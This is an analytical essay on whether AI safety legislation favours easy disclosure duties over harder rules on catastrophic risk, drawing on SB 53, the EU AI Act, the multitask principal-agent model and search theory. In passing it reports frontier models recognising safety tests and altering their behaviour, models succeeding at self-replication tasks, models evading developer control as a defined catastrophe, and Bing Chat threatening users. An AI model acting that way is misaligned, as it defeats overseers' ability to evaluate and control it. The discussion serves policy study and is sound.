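# Regulating the technically easy first: the streetlight effect in AI safety law

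## What the streetlight effect is and what makes a rule easy

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching for something where it is easiest to look instead of where it most likely is. Researchers use the term for a bias in their own work, in which they study what they can measure and neglect the rest of the question. Applied to the regulation of artificial intelligence, it describes a suspicion that legislatures require labels on synthetic images and published safety documents because firms can supply them cheaply and officials can check them quickly, while dangers that could kill many people, or that come from AI systems acting on their own, get less law than they deserve. This suspicion must be stated more exactly before anyone can test it against statutes and dates.

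### The joke and the principle

In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

The drunk was a later addition to the anecdote. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who is not described as drunk has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and looks for it in Copley Square. Another post in the same discussion, also titled *Joke*, records that Evan Esar's joke dictionary included the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost by 1945. In a Persian version of unknown date, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard because there is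 more light outside.

In a 1964 book on behavioural science, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to make a point about method. He blamed "the principle of the drunkard's search" for much wasted effort. He was first criticising philosophers of science, who admired tidy reconstructions of scientific logic but seldom asked whether these helped explain how scientists reason in practice. He thought behavioural scientists had the same fault. Noam Chomsky has since drawn a milder lesson from the story, that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice.

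Kaplan and Chomsky can both be right, because the joke covers two situations. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on the blog The Universe of Disco, distinguishes them. If a man knows he lost his wallet in the dark alley, he deceives himself by looking under the lamp. But if he doesn't know where he lost it, it makes sense to look under the lamp first, as long as he is prepared to search the alley afterward.

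Suppose, for example, that the wallet has a 30 per cent chance of lying under the lamp and a 70 per cent chance of lying in the dark alley. If the wallet is in the place being searched, ten minutes of searching will find it 90 per cent of the time under the lamp and 20 per cent of the time in the alley. The first ten minutes would then succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 under the lamp and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 in the alley, so the searcher should start under the lamp. If that search fails, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 per cent. Another ten minutes there would succeed about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent in the alley, so the searcher should then move to the alley.

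The calculation works because a searcher who finds nothing under the streetlight learns that the keys are more likely to be elsewhere. Legislatures get poorer feedback. A parliament that requires labels will, with luck, get them, but it learns nothing from that success about the size of the problems that are harder to regulate.

### A definition for law

AI law shows the streetlight effect if all of the following hold:

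1. Order: easy duties come earlier than hard ones, or more often.
2. Cause: they do so because they are easy.
3. Neglect: larger risks get weaker or later rules as a result.

A timeline of statutes can show which duties came first, but not why. Easy duties might come first because the harm they address already has victims, as intimate deepfakes do. Or lawmakers might deliberately start with them to learn something before committing to more. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. They present California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way out, since it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. If that was the legislature's aim, it chose an easy rule to help it write harder ones later. To establish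 the cause, one would have to compare duties that address risks of similar size and see whether the easier ones still tended to come first.

Neglect is harder still to show, because it involves a comparison with laws that nobody passed. If a labelling law used up no time or political will that would otherwise have gone into a rule on dangerous models, it caused no neglect, even if the law covers labelling far more thoroughly than dangerous models. Neglect can also have other causes. If a legislature leaves catastrophic risk unregulated because companies lobbied it to, the public is just as exposed, but the streetlight effect is not the cause.

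The charge also assumes that catastrophic risks are the larger ones, which not everyone accepts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that putting a probability on the risk from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. Someone who agrees with them could accept that lawmakers regulate the easy things first because they are easy, and still see nothing wrong. Casper and his co-authors draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, as discussed below.

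### Easy to enact, easy to comply with, easy to verify

A duty can be easy in different ways, and arguments about AI law often slide from one to another.

A rule is easy to enact when hardly anyone opposes it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law, bans publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent. It passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. A rule that is easy to enact can still take work to follow. Social media companies must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice, which requires staff, procedures and a way to deal with false claims.

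A rule is easy to comply with when firms already do what it requires, or could start at little cost. The duty to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, is a good example. When California's legislature made such frameworks compulsory it acknowledged in the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. (It added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.)

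Compliance with a rule is easy to verify when an official can check it from outside the company. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* specifies that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, so an inspector can check for it by opening the chatbot.

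A rule can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. Anyone with a browser can confirm publication, but it is harder to confirm that a developer's engineers followed the framework. An order to withdraw a model from the market could cost the developer a fortune, yet a regulator could check compliance by trying to buy access. The phrase "easy rule" is best kept for a duty that takes little money or effort to meet and to check, with ease of enactment treated separately. This separation is useful because rival explanations of the order in which AI law develops rely on different kinds of ease. The view that law follows measurement is about ease of verification, while the view that it follows politics is about ease of enactment.

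Ease also affects which companies a law covers. Several laws single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and need some way to identify them. California defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies able to evaluate the models themselves. They say that how much a bad proxy matters depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. A misclassified model means a little needless paperwork for a company if the law only requires registration, but the mistake is serious if the law bans certain uses.

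### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues generalize this contrast between paperwork and bans. They define substantive regulation as limits on what a developer may do with an AI system, and process regulation as limits on how the developer does it. Their example comes from food law, where a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

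Process rules and substantive rules can cover the same subject. Casper and colleagues recommend fifteen process goals, including a duty to document whether a developer has any protocol for shutting its models down. A developer with no protocol could comply by saying so. A power for the state to order a shutdown would be substantive, because a developer could not comply with the order by producing a document. A required level of security is harder to classify, since security is part of how a developer works, but it is better classed as substantive because a firm has to achieve the level and cannot merely describe it.

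Casper and colleagues argue that poor understanding of AI risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing understanding. On this view, a sensible legislature could choose to start with the easy duties, provided they do yield evidence.

That proviso matters because process rules vary a good deal. The list of fifteen runs from independent risk assessments and incident reports to provenance labels, which are visible notices, metadata records or watermarks showing that AI made a piece of content. A watermark helps an investigator trace a forged video but reveals very little about whether the model behind it could help somebody build a weapon. Some process rules don't require a firm to tell anyone anything, so a developer could carry out a compulsory risk assessment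 and keep the results to itself. A disclosure duty is a process rule that requires information to reach the public or a regulator.

### Type of duty and type of risk

Existing law uses both disclosure rules and substantive rules for small harms and for catastrophes. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Everyday risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | EU AI Act, Article 50: tell people when they are dealing with an AI; mark and label synthetic content | California's SB 53: publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state |
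| Substantive duty | TAKE IT DOWN Act: do not publish intimate images without consent; remove them within 48 hours of notice | EU AI Act, Article 55: mitigate systemic risks; protect the model with adequate cybersecurity |

SB 53 least fits a simple pairing of easy rules with lesser harms. Its duties are mainly publishing and reporting, but its subject is catastrophe, which the statute defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition also covers AI agents, which are systems that act on computers or in the world with little human direction. It includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control.

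Article 55 of the AI Act differs from the Act's labelling rules in both the difficulty of compliance and the severity of the risks it covers. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a category that includes catastrophe but is broader, and to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, which explains part of the Act's reasoning, adds that providers should evaluate a model before they first put it on the market. Some of this is paperwork, but mitigating risks and securing the model and its infrastructure require more than that.

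The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the example in the remaining cell. It is substantive because it adds new crimes to the Communications Act of 1934, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The AI Act's bans on certain manipulative and surveillance practices, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes, would also have worked as an example.

Article 50 also covers agents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The European Commission confirms that this duty does not apply to systems that communicate only with other machines. An agent therefore has to identify itself as artificial when it emails a clerk, but not when it works through a server without contacting anyone.

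Anyone who says AI law has a streetlight effect has to specify what lawmakers are favoring. SB 53 is evidence that they prefer disclosure to restraint, but it is evidence against the claim that they prefer regulating everyday harms to regulating catastrophic ones.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether the pattern exists, and the answer may depend on whether one counts statutes, compares when duties took effect, or looks at which risks the laws cover.

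People who see a pattern disagree about its cause. Lawmakers may write rules for what they can measure. They may deliberately start with disclosure because they know too little to do more. Or they may pass whatever powerful companies will tolerate. These explanations can all be partly true, but the remedy for the first is better measurement, for the second patience, and for the third a political fight.

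Some duties that look easy may be harder than they look. A line of text saying "made with AI" is easy to add, but Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. That is an engineering specification, and it is hard to meet if people try to remove the marks.

Passing easy duties first may help or hinder harder ones. A legislature with a disclosure statute has the reports to argue from, but it can also say that it has already acted. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step that should not be the last. Two sets of harder proposals have followed, though neither is yet law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington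 block unsafe models*, reports on a draft federal bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block dangerous models and override state AI laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

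## The view that law follows what can be measured

One explanation for a streetlight effect in AI law is that legislators depend on evidence, and researchers collect evidence most easily about harms they can measure. The case for this view draws on computer scientists, on legal scholars and on two economists who wrote about wages long before anyone regulated AI. Put together, their arguments run like this:

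1. Researchers know most about AI harms that are easy to measure or that have happened before.
2. Lawmakers who wait for evidence therefore act on those harms and leave the others.
3. The harms they leave include some of the largest.
4. Once a law penalises firms over work that officials can check, firms move effort into it from safety work that nobody can check.
5. The checkable duty then stands in for harder regulation that would have dealt with the larger harms.

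Someone who accepts only the first three premises thinks that AI law has gaps, while someone who also accepts the last two thinks that the easy duties make those gaps worse.

### The harms researchers can measure

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is biased before any lawmaker sees it. One of their examples is social bias in language models. A developer can train a model not to make hostile remarks about a demographic group and easily test whether the training worked. Models with this training still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. A regulator who relied on the easy test would conclude the bias was gone.

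Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, can mislead in a similar way. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and others that many benchmarks of harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents to sway a jury.

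Evidence is scarcest for harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). A regulator could learn even less about a rarer kind of disaster from a clean record of the same length.

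Researchers have nonetheless learned to measure some of the capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported that some models complete cybersecurity tasks at expert level and succeed more than 60 per cent of the time on benchmark tests of self-replication. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites these results but points out that a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Frontier models can also recognise safety tests, with accuracy approaching 80 per cent, and adjust their behaviour. The premise therefore needs narrowing, because researchers can now measure a good deal of what a dangerous model could do but much less of how it will behave outside tests.

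### From evidence to legislation

Biased evidence leads to biased law only if lawmakers insist on evidence before they act, and some do. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI catastrophes, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to veto it in a letter that said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues quote both, and reply that a policy focused too heavily on existing evidence "will systematically neglect certain problems".

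Those problems need not be catastrophic. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, used the same argument against rules on AI discrimination, saying there was no "massive evidence" of it. Kaminski (2022), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds that risk regulation inherently struggles with harms that people dispute or that nobody can quantify. So on the measurement view, lawmakers will favour the harms they can count, whether everyday or catastrophic. A country that labelled deepfakes and ignored subtle discrimination would fit this view.

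But waiting for evidence can be sensible. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise at length, hold that a risk should meet a high evidentiary standard before it justifies a highly committal policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents the same evidence dilemma as Ziosi and colleagues, and lists harmful policies among the possible results of acting too soon. On this account, a legislature that imposes light duties where evidence is thin is matching its rules to the strength of the evidence, and has no streetlight problem. Casper and colleagues accept this reasoning only in part, and only for substantive rules.

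Existing law also shows that legislators sometimes act before a harm has occurred. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any AI system had caused a catastrophe of the kind the statute defines, and the EU included duties on systemic risk in the AI Act a year earlier. Still, limited evidence about such risks may be one reason why SB 53 relies on disclosure.

### Rare and extreme harms

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Noam Kolt, 2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, gives the fullest defence of the claim that lawmakers are missing some of the largest harms. Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an event that has an extreme impact, is hard to predict, and is easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's candidates include a cyberattack on aviation systems, the use of drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons, and a slow loss of trust in democratic institutions.

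Kolt gives two reasons why lawmakers overlook such events. People generally neglect rare events with large consequences, and conventional risk analysis reinforces this by encouraging officials to dismiss risks that look improbable or that they cannot quantify.

Kolt does not expect the market to make up for the neglect either. Developers compete to release the most capable system, and they bear only a fraction of the harm their systems cause. If an AI coding tool introduces a security flaw into a program, the people who suffer most are the program's users, who may never have used the tool and would struggle to sue its maker. Each user may also lose too little to have much reason to sue, even if the total loss is large.

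Kolt found the same neglect in the draft AI Act. The draft treated AI mainly as a matter of product safety, so it addressed harm to individual consumers but did little about harm to society as a whole. It also let providers of general-purpose systems avoid the requirements for high-risk uses by adding a sentence to the instructions that excluded those uses. The final Act closed much of this gap with the systemic-risk duties of Article 55, so Kolt's legal examples have dated more than his account of why lawmakers overlook extreme risks.

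Sceptics object that nobody knows whether these risks are large. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, no meaningful probability exists, a legislator would have nothing to put into a cost-benefit calculation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues in reply that governments have long regulated under uncertainty and that the sceptics have not engaged with this history.

Kolt proposes giving more weight to worst cases. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI models would cost $10 billion and prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The scheme pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 per cent. If experts cannot say whether the chance is 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent, cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. The maximin rule does give one, because it selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $10 billion with licensing and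 $1 trillion without it, so maximin favours licensing.

Maximin would favour licensing just as firmly if the disaster were almost impossible, so few people defend it as a general guide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, thinks it is usually unsuitable for public policy and reserves it for risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Regulation also has bad outcomes. Kolt concedes that heavy restrictions could slow the development of tools that make AI safer, and once those losses are counted, maximin may not favour the stricter law so clearly.

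### What a measured duty does inside a firm

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason to doubt that a law covering only measurable things is better than no law. It considers employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is schools that pay teachers according to test scores. Critics fear that teachers paid this way will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

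In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides her hours between two tasks, and how much the work tires her depends only on her total hours. Her employer can measure her output on the first task, perhaps imperfectly, but not on the second. He pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output. Only time spent on the first task raises her pay, so any bonus, however small, leads her to spend all her hours on it. Without a bonus, she has no preference between the tasks and will divide her time as the employer asks, up to the number of hours she is willing to work for the fixed sum.

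If the job is worthless without the second task, the employer does best to pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and frustrating. A bonus would lead the contractor to work faster but with less care and courtesy, which are hard to measure.

In practice people have some reason of their own to do unmeasured work, so a bonus draws away only part of their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this case as well. If the employer can measure the first task without error, it is

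bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on the first task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the second. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the second task rises as she does more of it. When the tasks compete for her time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁, or even zero or negative if the second, unmeasured task is valuable enough. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

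When the model is applied to AI law, the regulator takes the place of the employer, the developer that of the worker, and a fine that of the bonus. For example, a developer's safety team might have 100 hours a week to divide between writing documents, which the regulator checks, and testing models for dangerous behaviour, which the regulator cannot observe. Both tasks have diminishing returns. For the company, another hour of documents is worth $2,000 divided by the hours already spent on documents, and another hour of testing is worth $8,000 divided by the hours already spent on testing. The company gains most when another hour is worth the same in either task, which happens at 20 hours of documents and 80 of testing, where both figures are $100.

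Now a law introduces fines for missing documents, and the $2,000 rises to $8,000. The balance moves to 50 hours of each.

| | Documents | Testing | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 20 hours | 80 hours | $100 |
| After the law, with a fixed team | 50 hours | 50 hours | $160 |
| After the law, with new staff at $100 an hour | 80 hours | 80 hours | $100 |

With a fixed team, testing falls by 30 hours, although it is as useful as before and nobody at the company has acted in bad faith. In the last row, the company can hire equally good people at $100 an hour, so it hires until another hour of work is worth only $100, and testing returns to 80 hours. The documents therefore displace testing only if skilled staff or their managers' attention is scarce.

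A legislature can also write a reporting duty so that it leads to more testing. A developer cannot report test results without running tests, so a law that requires detailed results has this effect, while one that requires only a statement of policy does not.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied what happened when a federal programme began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in the United States. Scores rose on the dimensions of care that the programme published and fell on those it did not. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they spent on quality, which suggests that they shifted effort towards the published dimensions. The programme resembles AI law in that it required only disclosure. But families responded to the scores when choosing a home, so better scores could win customers. Few people choose a chatbot by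 reading its developer's safety framework, and a developer that expects no readers may put little effort into the document, which would leave more time for testing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could leave the documents to a compliance department and the testing to researchers, so that paperwork wouldn't take time from testing. But the people writing the documents would know less about the models, and the documents could become less accurate about what the engineers do.

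The multitask model describes how firms respond to rules. It can support the claim that an easy duty leads a company to neglect other work, but not the claim that a parliament chose the duty because it was easy.

### Labels as a symbolic substitute

Firms may also adopt the committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing their practices or the risks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, calls this symbolic compliance. The idea comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments whose procedures did not necessarily bring real reform.

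Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, apply the idea to watermarks. Laws call for robust watermarks without specifying how robust, so a firm can install a weak one and claim to comply. Firms have good reasons to do this, because announcing a watermark improves their public image at low cost, while a strong system that outsiders can verify requires secure infrastructure and may drive users to competitors that don't watermark their content. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that watermarking risks becoming "a symbolic substitute for the more demanding components of effective AI regulation".

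That sentence covers two kinds of substitution, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. Nemecek and colleagues explain in detail why a company would substitute a weak watermark for a strong one, but they do not identify a legislature that passed a watermarking law and then dropped a harder measure because of it. The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample, since it contains both labelling duties and duties on systemic risk. Nemecek and colleagues want technical standards, independent audits and penalties, not fewer watermarks. They respond to the worry that labels create false confidence by attributing the problem to unaudited labels.

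The duties that firms treat as a formality are not always the easy ones. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a workshop in which software developers sorted the requirements of AI regulation by effort and impact. They rated technical documentation for auditors as low in impact, despite the substantial effort it took. They rated telling users that they are dealing with an AI, one of the easiest requirements to meet, as high in impact because it served the people who used the product. One workshop is limited evidence, but it suggests that developers treat a duty as a formality when they see no use in it, regardless of the effort it takes.

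Even sincere disclosure may fail against the hardest risks. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that disclosure works best where secrecy is the only obstacle. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any trained statistician could assess it if the law forced publication. Disclosure helps much less when a model behaves differently under test, or when a company writes the safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He admits that he cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions, because the most capable systems had the weakest oversight.

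Rost also observes that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how the system works, and can check fairly easily whether the company obeyed. If ease of checking decided which laws passed, powers to withdraw or shut down models should have come early and spread widely. The AI Act does let authorities withdraw systems that break its rules, but in California and in Congress such powers are still proposals. A defender of the measurement view can reply that the decision to issue the order is still hard to check, because an official who wants to shut down a model before it does any harm needs evidence that it is dangerous.

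## The view that disclosure is the right first step

Some people who accept that researchers measure some AI harms far better than others still want legislatures to begin with technically easy duties, such as disclosure. Casper and colleagues, who supply much of the argument about biased evidence, hold both views. The experts who advised California in 2025 also held both, as did at least one large AI developer until recently. Supporters of this view value an early disclosure duty for the information it produces, and expect legislators to use that information when they decide what to do next.

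### Why weak evidence favours process rules

AI companies hold much of the evidence that a legislature might wait for before regulating AI. Microsoft, for example, is better placed than any outsider to explain why Bing Chat threatened its users. If lawmakers refuse to require disclosure until they have proof of danger, and companies are free to withhold that proof, lawmakers may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues would therefore pass process rules, such as disclosure requirements, without waiting for the evidence that a substantive rule may need.

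Even a misguided reporting duty produces information that helps a legislature decide whether it needs a ban. The table groups the fifteen process goals by purpose.

| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice |
| Basic facts about each model | Registration of frontier models, including those the developer will not release; a statement of intended uses, behaviour and scale; a record of computing power, its supplier and its location |
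| Risks and safeguards | An internal risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; a plan for reducing risks to society; a summary of security measures; a record of any shutdown procedure |
| Events after release | Periodic reports on uses and effects; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Outside scrutiny | Redacted documents for the public and full copies for the authorities; a power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers; protection for whistleblowers |

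None of the fifteen assumes that one particular risk is the serious one. A legislator worried about biased hiring software and another worried about engineered viruses could both vote for independent risk assessments. This partly answers the streetlight criticism, because a duty to assess every kind of risk requires developers to examine risks that researchers have done little to measure.

Most of the list is paperwork, and a developer could in principle complete all of it and change nothing. Casper and colleagues rely on outside scrutiny to prevent this. At present, a company that writes down a danger creates evidence against itself. Casper and colleagues cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 California case that the company lost after its staff had put risks in writing. Under a duty to document, a developer can no longer choose to stay silent. If it records a serious danger and releases the model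 anyway, it will have to explain itself to a court when somebody gets hurt. If it leaves the danger out, the victim's lawyer can produce a competitor's assessment that includes it. Finding and fixing the danger may then be the cheapest option. Casper and colleagues call this the 7D effect, for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

If they are right, paperwork need not crowd out testing the way Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. The threat of a lawsuit would make both documents and testing more valuable to the safety team dividing its 100 hours between them. But this is a prediction about incentives, and it depends on courts using the documents. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues surveyed had given courts the power to compare the documents.

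Companies might object to the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already promised to do the most onerous things on the list, such as risk assessments. Companies might also fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree that it could, but don't see this as a defect. They argue that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about what it is consuming.

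### California's expert working group

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to help the state find another approach. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know and outsiders check it.

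Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, was also the first author of the article on evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticize. The two sides disagree about how much proof a strict rule needs, but they recommend many of the same first steps, including published safety practices, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

The working group started from the observation that the evidence was uneven. Scams, intimate deepfakes, bias and violations of privacy had already done clear harm. Evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete, and experts disagreed about whether society-wide harm was months or decades away. The group did not conclude that California should wait for a disaster, observing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Policy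 could also draw on modelling, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries.

Two of its comparisons are with companies that knew more than the public did. Tobacco manufacturers privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while funding statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The working group thinks AI developers hold a similar advantage in information, though it does not attribute the same motives to them. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they make public. They averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

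Disclosure can conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies could publish much more with little harm to any of the three. The companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

For incident reports, the working group recommends starting with a narrow set of tightly defined harms and widening it as reports come in. California's data-breach law developed this way, as legislators amended it several times to cover new kinds of information. Starting with easily defined harms lets officials learn from the first reports, while a broad definition at the outset might overwhelm them with trivial ones.

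The group regards transparency as a means to accountability, but one that is "often insufficient" without verification. It therefore wants legal protection for outside researchers who test models for dangers. Under their current terms of service, many developers can ban or even sue these researchers.

SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put these recommendations into law, but legislators kept more of the disclosure than of the verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing, calls the bill "very light-touch" and reports that its sponsors, to meet opponents' concerns, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill requires a developer to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, but sets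 no standard for the content of that explanation.

### Developers and researchers who wanted disclosure first

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) makes a developer's case for disclosure. Companies and governments might need years to agree on safety standards, and methods of evaluating models go out of date within months, so detailed rules would be obsolete almost as soon as officials wrote them. Meanwhile, a law could require the disclosures that companies now make voluntarily, so that they could not stop when their models became more dangerous. It could also make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, which would give employees a clear violation to report under existing whistleblower laws. The disclosures would also help policymakers decide whether to regulate further.

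Such a law would have required little change from Anthropic. In its response to the working group's draft, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations already matched its own practice and that of other frontier companies. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence that the duties would change what leading developers do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the reasoning behind this position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, the company believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might itself act against human interests, but it was less sure what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A strict law written then could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Transparency would let the public and scientists watch the risks develop,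 and legislators could then aim a stricter law at the worst of them.

Others would plan the later steps from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government before they train a frontier model. As models become more capable, developers would also have to submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might need approval in advance, as rocket launches do. Notification would take a company almost no effort, but it would tell a regulator about each training run in advance, and both later requirements depend on that knowledge.

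### The search in numbers

Search theory, the mathematics navies use to look for lost ships and submarines, supports starting with the easy place even when the lost thing is probably elsewhere. In the earlier example, the wallet had a 30 per cent chance of being under the lamp, but starting there would still make sense if the chance were much lower.

Suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.2 and in the park with probability 0.8. If they are under the lamp, one search there finds them with probability 0.9. If they are in the park, one search there finds them with probability only 0.1, because the park is dark. If both searches take the same effort, the better place to search is the one where the product of the two probabilities is higher. That is under the lamp, where the product is 0.18, compared with 0.08 in the park.

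| | Under the lamp | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Second search, if the first was under the lamp and failed | 0.024 × 0.9 ≈ 0.02 | 0.976 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 |

The best place to search first is under the lamp, even though the keys are four times as likely to be in the park. That search fails with probability 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If it does, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024. The park is then the better place to search by a wide margin, and it remains so for the next fifteen searches.

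Over ten searches, someone who looks only under the lamp finds the keys about 20 per cent of the time. Someone who searches once under the lamp and nine times in the park finds them 67 per cent of the time, so the drunk's mistake is staying under the lamp. Searching only in the park succeeds 52 per cent of the time, which means that even a searcher who is right about where the keys probably are does better by looking under the lamp first.

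A disclosure duty that gives officials information about risks they could not otherwise see is like carrying the lamp into the park. If moving the lamp uses up one search but raises the chance of success in the park from 10 to 30 per cent per search, the nine remaining searches will find the keys about 77 per cent of the time, which is better than any plan that leaves the lamp where it is. An independent risk assessment could provide such information, but a label on a synthetic image could not, at least about catastrophic risks.

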